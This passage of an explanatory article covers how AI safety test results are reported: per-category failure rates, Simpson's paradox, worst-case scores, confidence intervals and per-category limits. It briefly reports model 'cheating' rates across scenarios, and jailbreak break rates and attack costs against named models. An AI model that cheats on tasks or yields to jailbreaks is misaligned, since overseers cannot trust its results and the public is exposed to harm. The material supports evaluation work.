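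Combining the methods can offset some of their weaknesses. A developer could take test prompts from recent records, estimate the new model's failure probability on each with importance sampling, and extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities. This would forecast the new model's failures on realistic prompts, including failures too rare to appear in the test. This approach would probably not have predicted the PyPI attack, which depended on a network setting that Anthropic believed was off.

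## Reporting by category and by worst case

Readers see only the failure rates that testers publish. A report can give a rate for every hazard category or highlight the worst ones. Both keep information that an average loses, but each category has fewer prompts than the whole test, so its rate is less certain.

### From model cards to hazard trackers

Disaggregated evaluation reports results separately for each group. In its early uses in AI, these were groups of people. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from photos. The systems misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The next year, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed model cards, short documents that developers publish with a model. A card describes the model's intended use and breaks down its test results by age,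 gender or skin type, and by combinations of these.

Solon Barocas and colleagues cautioned in 2021 that such evaluations are simple in concept but depend on many choices, including which groups to compare. Hazard categories raise the same problem, because two very different failures can share a category. Anthropic distinguishes requests for harmful output, such as instructions for self-harm, from harmless requests that carry a high risk of unintended harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. The two need different fixes, since a model can refuse the first kind of request but has to answer the second correctly, so separate failure rates would be useful.

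Gray Swan's tracker is a current example of disaggregated reporting. It covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models, and each model has a page with every result Gray Swan has for it. The tracker groups the results into nine risk areas, of which four are catastrophic (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and five are general (such as bias and data protection). The front page doesn't combine the results into one score.

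| Model | Chemical: chance of a break in one attempt | Biological: chance of a break in one attempt | Cheating: share of runs | Results available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 8 |

On all three tests, Astra does better than Sol and Sol does better than Neon, so a reader can rank them on these tests without choosing weights. A drawback of the format is that nobody can compare two models on a test that only one of them took, and the last column shows that Astra has twice as many results as Neon.

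Some averaging also remains inside each figure. The cheating rate, for example, is a mean over 25 scenarios.

In MLCommons' jailbreak test, Maple and colleagues rate each response from 0 to 2 for both legitimization (how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable) and enablement (how much practical help it gives). In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. A response that praises a bombing and one that explains how to build the bomb therefore each count as one violation, but the separate ratings distinguish them.

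The nine reviewers who agreed closely on which responses were violating agreed less on the finer ratings, with a reliability of only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement.

### Safer in every category, worse overall

A model can have a lower failure rate than another in every category but a higher failure rate overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Suppose Models G and H each receive 1,000 requests from real users.

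| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 20 failures in 400 (5.0%) | 8 failures in 100 (8.0%) |
| Offensive language | 3 failures in 600 (0.5%) | 9 failures in 900 (1.0%) |
| All requests | 23 failures in 1,000 (2.3%) | 17 failures in 1,000 (1.7%) |

Model G is safer than Model H on both weapons and offensive language, but its pooled failure rate is higher because it received four times as many weapons requests. If Model H had received the same requests as Model G, it would have failed about 38 times (8% of 400 plus 1% of 600).

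The paradox can't arise when both models take the same test, because every category then has the same weight for each model. It can arise when testers compare incident counts from real use, compare this year's results with last year's after changing the mix of prompts, or drop different prompts for different models. Testers usually fix this by choosing one mix of categories and applying it to both models. Model G then has the lower rate whichever mix they choose.

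The pooled rates are still correct. Model G did produce more failures, and a regulator who wants to know how much harm each product caused should count them. Adjusting for the mix of requests can even mislead if a model's behaviour affects which requests it gets. If people with weapons questions choose a model because it has a reputation for answering them, those requests are partly a result of its poor safety.

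### Three worst-case scores

Worst-case scores reduce the category rates to one number again, but they leave out the good results. The simplest is the minimum over categories from the earlier comparison of averages. In terms of failure rates, it becomes a maximum:

worst-category failure rate = the largest fₖ

Here fₖ is the failure rate in category k. Model B, which failed on 10% of weapons prompts and nothing else, scores 10%.

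Worst-group accuracy is the same idea in machine learning research:

worst-group accuracy = the smallest, over all groups g, of P(correct answer | case is in g)

In 2020, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues described an image classifier that identified hair colour correctly in about 95% of celebrity photos but in fewer than half of the photos of blond men, who were rare in its training data. In a safety test, the equivalent group can be a hazard, a language, or a combination such as weapons requests in Hindi.

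The worst-share average is less extreme. To calculate it, testers choose a share of the categories, such as the worst quarter, and average their failure rates. With K categories of equal weight and a share β, let m = βK. Then:

worst-share average = (f₍₁₎ + f₍₂₎ + ... + f₍ₘ₎) / m

The rates are sorted from highest to lowest, starting with f₍₁₎. If four categories have failure rates of 8%, 3%, 1% and 0%, the average of the worst half is 5.5%. The average of the worst quarter is 8%, the same as the worst-category rate. With a share of 100%, the score is the ordinary category average of 3%.

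In finance, the same measure has the name conditional value at risk (CVaR), and investors use it to estimate their average loss on the worst days. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that it equals the smallest value, over all cut-offs t, of:

t + (1/β) × the mean of max(0, L − t)

L is the loss in each case. For the four categories above with β = 0.5 and t = 3%, the formula gives 3% + 2 × 1.25% = 5.5%. It also works when the share doesn't correspond to a whole number of categories.

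Testers can also apply it to single responses, but only if they grade severity. With pass/fail labels, every model that fails at least 0.1% of the time gets the same score, because its worst 0.1% of responses are all failures. With the severity units from the earlier example, the worst ten of Model C's 10,000 responses average about 51 units of harm, and Model D's average about 1,041. Model D's figure depends almost entirely on one set of weapons instructions, so a test that missed it would again make Model D look safer.

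### The most frequent failures may not be the most severe

Choosing the worst categories by failure rate alone can leave out the most severe harms, as MLCommons' jailbreak results show. In Maple and colleagues' results, the categories with the highest failure rates under attack are intellectual property, hate and privacy, at 22.66%, 21.79% and 20.60%. These three average 21.7%, compared with 18.65% for all eleven categories. Weapons ranks sixth, at 17.85%, and child sexual exploitation has the lowest rate.

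The way the test defines a violation may explain part of this. In intellectual property, hate, privacy, defamation and sexual content, the output itself is the harm, so a model can violate the standard just by writing a hateful speech or copying out a protected text. To violate it on weapons, a model has to give actionable help or treat the behaviour as acceptable. The rates therefore measure somewhat different things, and the category with the highest rate may be the easiest one to fail.

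Ranking the hazards by how much their rates rose under attack gives a different worst three: violent crimes, weapons and non-violent crimes. Their rates rose by an average of 13.6 percentage points, compared with 7.57 overall. These three are closer to what most people mean by the worst hazards, but only by luck, because the increase doesn't measure severity either.

Testers can avoid this by first sorting categories by severity, then reporting the worst rate within each level. If they put weapons, violent crimes, self-harm and child sexual exploitation in the top level, the worst rate in that level is 17.85%, for weapons. A copyright problem then can't displace a weapons problem from the summary, however common it is. Testers could also rank categories by expected harm, which requires giving each category a severity weight.

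The order of the categories is also uncertain. Each category's rate comes from only 24 prompts, though each prompt was tested with many models and attacks. If failure rates within a category have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across prompts, the category's rate has a standard error of about 3 points (15/√24). The first- and fourth-ranked categories differ by only 2.2 points, and grader error adds further uncertainty.

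A worst-case score also makes more sense when the attacker can choose the case. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest models within reach. Attackers can also try different attack methods and keep whichever one works. But someone who wants a nerve agent gains nothing from a model's weakness on copyright. The worst rate across attacks or models is therefore a fair guide to that person's chances of success, while the worst rate across hazards may be irrelevant.

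### Why the worst category looks worse than it is

The worst category in a test is partly the unluckiest. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 1% in each of 12 categories, and testers send it 100 prompts in each. The chance that a given category shows three or more failures is 7.9%. The chance that at least one of the twelve does is:

1 − (1 − 0.079)^12 ≈ 63%

So nearly two times in three, at least one category will show a failure rate of 3% or more, even though all the categories have the same true failure rate. On average, the worst category will show about 2.9%. Averaging the worst three categories helps only a little, since the result is still about 2.2%. Repeating the test doesn't remove the bias if testers pick the worst category again each time, because a different category may do badly by chance.

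Worst-case scores therefore penalise companies that test more hazards, even if their models are no worse.

Small samples can also hide a weak category. If the true failure rate is 3% on weapons and 1% in every other category, 100 weapons prompts have about a 5% chance of producing no failures, which would make the category with the highest failure rate look like the best one.

### Making category results more reliable

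Larger samples help the most. With 1,000 prompts in each of the 12 categories, the chance that any category shows a failure rate of 2% or more falls to about 4%. Maple and colleagues similarly note that the 24 prompts per hazard in their own test are the smallest sample in the process and the easiest to enlarge.

If testers can't run that many prompts, they can use more of the ones they have in the categories where failures are most severe. Suppose they have 1,200 prompts and use 300 in each of three severe categories instead of 100. If the model had no failures in one of these categories, the upper bound on its failure rate there would be 1% instead of 3%. The other nine categories would have about 33 prompts each, and their bounds would rise to about 9%. This is worthwhile if those nine cover minor harms such as swearing. But the severe categories would then make up three-quarters of a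 pooled average, so testers should use stated category weights for any overall score.

Confidence intervals show how little a small sample can establish. For three failures in 100 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, which includes the example's true rate of 1%. With twelve such intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true rate can be as high as 46% if the results are independent. To keep that chance below 5%, testers can use 99.6% intervals, which would run from about 0.2% to 12% for the same three failures. With intervals that wide, testers usually can't say which category is the worst.

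Partial pooling is a compromise between a category's own rate and the overall rate. A simple version adds some imaginary prompts to each category, with failures at the overall rate:

adjusted rate = (failures + m × overall rate) / (prompts + m)

The number of imaginary prompts, m, should be large if the categories differ little beyond chance and small if they differ a lot. With m = 200 and an overall rate of 1%, a category with 3 failures in 100 prompts has an adjusted rate of (3 + 2) / 300, or 1.7%. A category with 30 failures in 1,000 prompts has an adjusted rate of (30 + 2) / 1,200, or 2.7%, because a larger sample needs less adjustment.

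Partial pooling, however, brings compensation back. A model that fails on 10 of 100 weapons prompts would get an adjusted rate of 4% with the same settings, because it does well in other categories. Statisticians can estimate m from the data, but eleven similar categories may outweigh one that really is different. For tail failures, it is safer to publish the raw counts next to the adjusted rates, and to pool a severe category only with others likely to fail for the same reasons.

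None of these methods helps if testers draw the categories after seeing the results. Ten failures on 100 weapons prompts are a rate of 10%, but the rate falls to 1% if testers put those prompts in a broader "illegal activity" category with 900 prompts that caused no failures. A critic could instead divide the weapons prompts until one small group showed a rate of 50%. Testers can rule out both by publishing the categories, the number of prompts in each and the scores they plan to report before the test. They can still report a surprising group they find later, as long as they label it as such and test it again with new prompts.

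### Limits for each category

Instead of ranking categories, testers can set a limit for each one. The model passes only if:

fₖ ≤ Lₖ for every category k

Lₖ is the highest acceptable failure rate in category k. A model that exceeds the limit in any category fails the whole test, so good results on politeness can't offset an unacceptable failure rate on weapons instructions. The rule resembles the separate thresholds in developers' safety frameworks, but it applies to measured failure rates.

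If limits are based on expected harm, more severe harms need stricter limits. If a tester accepts swear words in 1% of responses and considers weapons instructions 10,000 times as bad, the matching limit for weapons instructions is one in a million. To show that a model meets this limit, the tester would need to run about three million prompts without a failure. Testers therefore need to support claims about such strict limits with the methods for estimating rare failures, or with evidence about filters and monitoring.

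Chance also affects which models pass. Suppose the limit is 2% in each of the 12 categories, with 100 prompts in each. A model with a true failure rate of 1% in every category would still fail the test 63% of the time, by exceeding the limit in at least one category.

Testers can reduce such errors by comparing the limit with the interval instead of the measured rate. They then have to decide whether a model passes when the interval contains the limit. If a model fails only when the whole interval is above the limit, few good models will fail, but almost any model will pass a small test. If a model passes only when the whole interval is below the limit, the developer has to pay for a test large enough to show that the model is safe. The second rule suits weapons and self-harm, while the first is usually good enough for mild harms.

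*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a different kind of limit, FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It lists attacks that a leading model should withstand, all of which other developers already defend against. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. The standard is realistic because these defences exist, but like a grade based on a reference model, it depends on what the industry already does. It would omit any attack that no developer can stop, however dangerous. FAR.AI acknowledges that meeting the standard does not certify a model as secure.

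A weaker option is to print the worst category beside the headline score. Model B's result would read "99.0% safe overall; 90% on weapons". This adds only a few words, and most readers would see the problem at once. FAR.AI did something similar when it announced that Grok 4.5 broke for under $300 and that its weakest domain, cyberattacks, took only $24. A reader worried about biological weapons would still need the separate result for those.

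### Objections to publishing more numbers

A full breakdown can be too long to use. MLCommons' jailbreak test covers eight models, eleven hazards and eleven attacks, which makes 968 combinations. A hospital manager won't read that many results, and most would be based on too few responses to be reliable. Testers can instead put the decision and the severe category with the worst result first, then a table of categories, and leave the rest in a data file for specialists.

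Reporting more numbers also makes it easier to quote them selectively. A seller will quote the best category and a rival the worst. In the example where the true rate is 1% in every category, the rival could usually quote a measured rate of 3%. A single score prevents this by hiding bad categories from everyone. A fixed summary that always includes the worst severe category, with its interval, would make selective quotation easier to spot.

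The objection about comparison is harder to answer. If two models are equally good on average and their results in 12 categories are independent, the chance that one of them wins all 12 is 1 in 2,048. Real categories are related, so one model will win every category more often than that, but often each model will be better at something. A buyer then has to decide which harms matter most. With a single score, the tester has already made that decision for the buyer. Testers could help by publishing a score with stated weights and letting readers change them.

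Developers may also worry that a table of weak categories could help attackers decide where to start. Because a published result can't be recalled, Maple and colleagues judge each disclosure by the worst harm that could realistically follow. They publish failure rates by hazard and by type of attack, but withhold the prompts, templates and code. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the evidence under controlled conditions.

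The failure rate for a broad category helps an attacker much less than a working prompt would. It may also tell them little they couldn't learn cheaply, since $58 of random attempts could find a reusable attack on Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* named the weakest model and the domain where it was cheapest to attack, arguing that every weakness found already has a known defence, though FAR.AI still withheld some attacks. The risk is greater when a weakness is severe, specific and unfixed. A developer could then publish only that the model has breached its limit, give auditors the details, and release the rate after fixing the problem. Leaving the category out altogether would make the model look safer than it is.

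### One model reported in two ways

Suppose a developer tests Model J on 5,000 prompts and finds 40 violating responses. As a single score, the result is "99.2% safe".

The full report uses categories and limits that the developer published before the test. Weapons and self-harm, the two most severe categories, have three times as many prompts as the others. To keep the example simple, a category passes only if its whole 95% interval is below the limit.

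| Category | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1,500 | 9 | 0.6% | 0.3–1.1% | 0.3% | Fail |
| Self-harm | 1,500 | 0 | 0% | 0–0.25% | 0.3% | Pass |
| Cyberattacks | 500 | 3 | 0.6% | 0.1–1.7% | 2% | Pass |
| Fraud | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 0.3–2.3% | 3% | Pass |
| Hate | 500 | 9 | 1.8% | 0.8–3.4% | 5% | Pass |
| Offensive language | 500 | 14 | 2.8% | 1.5–4.7% | 5% | Pass |

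The headline becomes "Fails: weapons failure rate of 0.6%, twice the limit". Weighting the categories equally gives an average failure rate of 1.1%, so the overall score could as easily have been 98.9%. Offensive language has the highest failure rate, so a worst-category score would have directed the developer to that category.

The developer also has people read the nine weapons failures. In this example, seven repeat common knowledge in an approving tone. The other two give usable steps, both in reply to role-play prompts, so the safety team can start with prompts of that kind.

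Suppose the team instead trains Model J to swear less and cuts its failures on offensive language from 14 to 4. The single score rises to 99.4%, and a leaderboard would show an improvement, but the full report would show that the model still fails on weapons.
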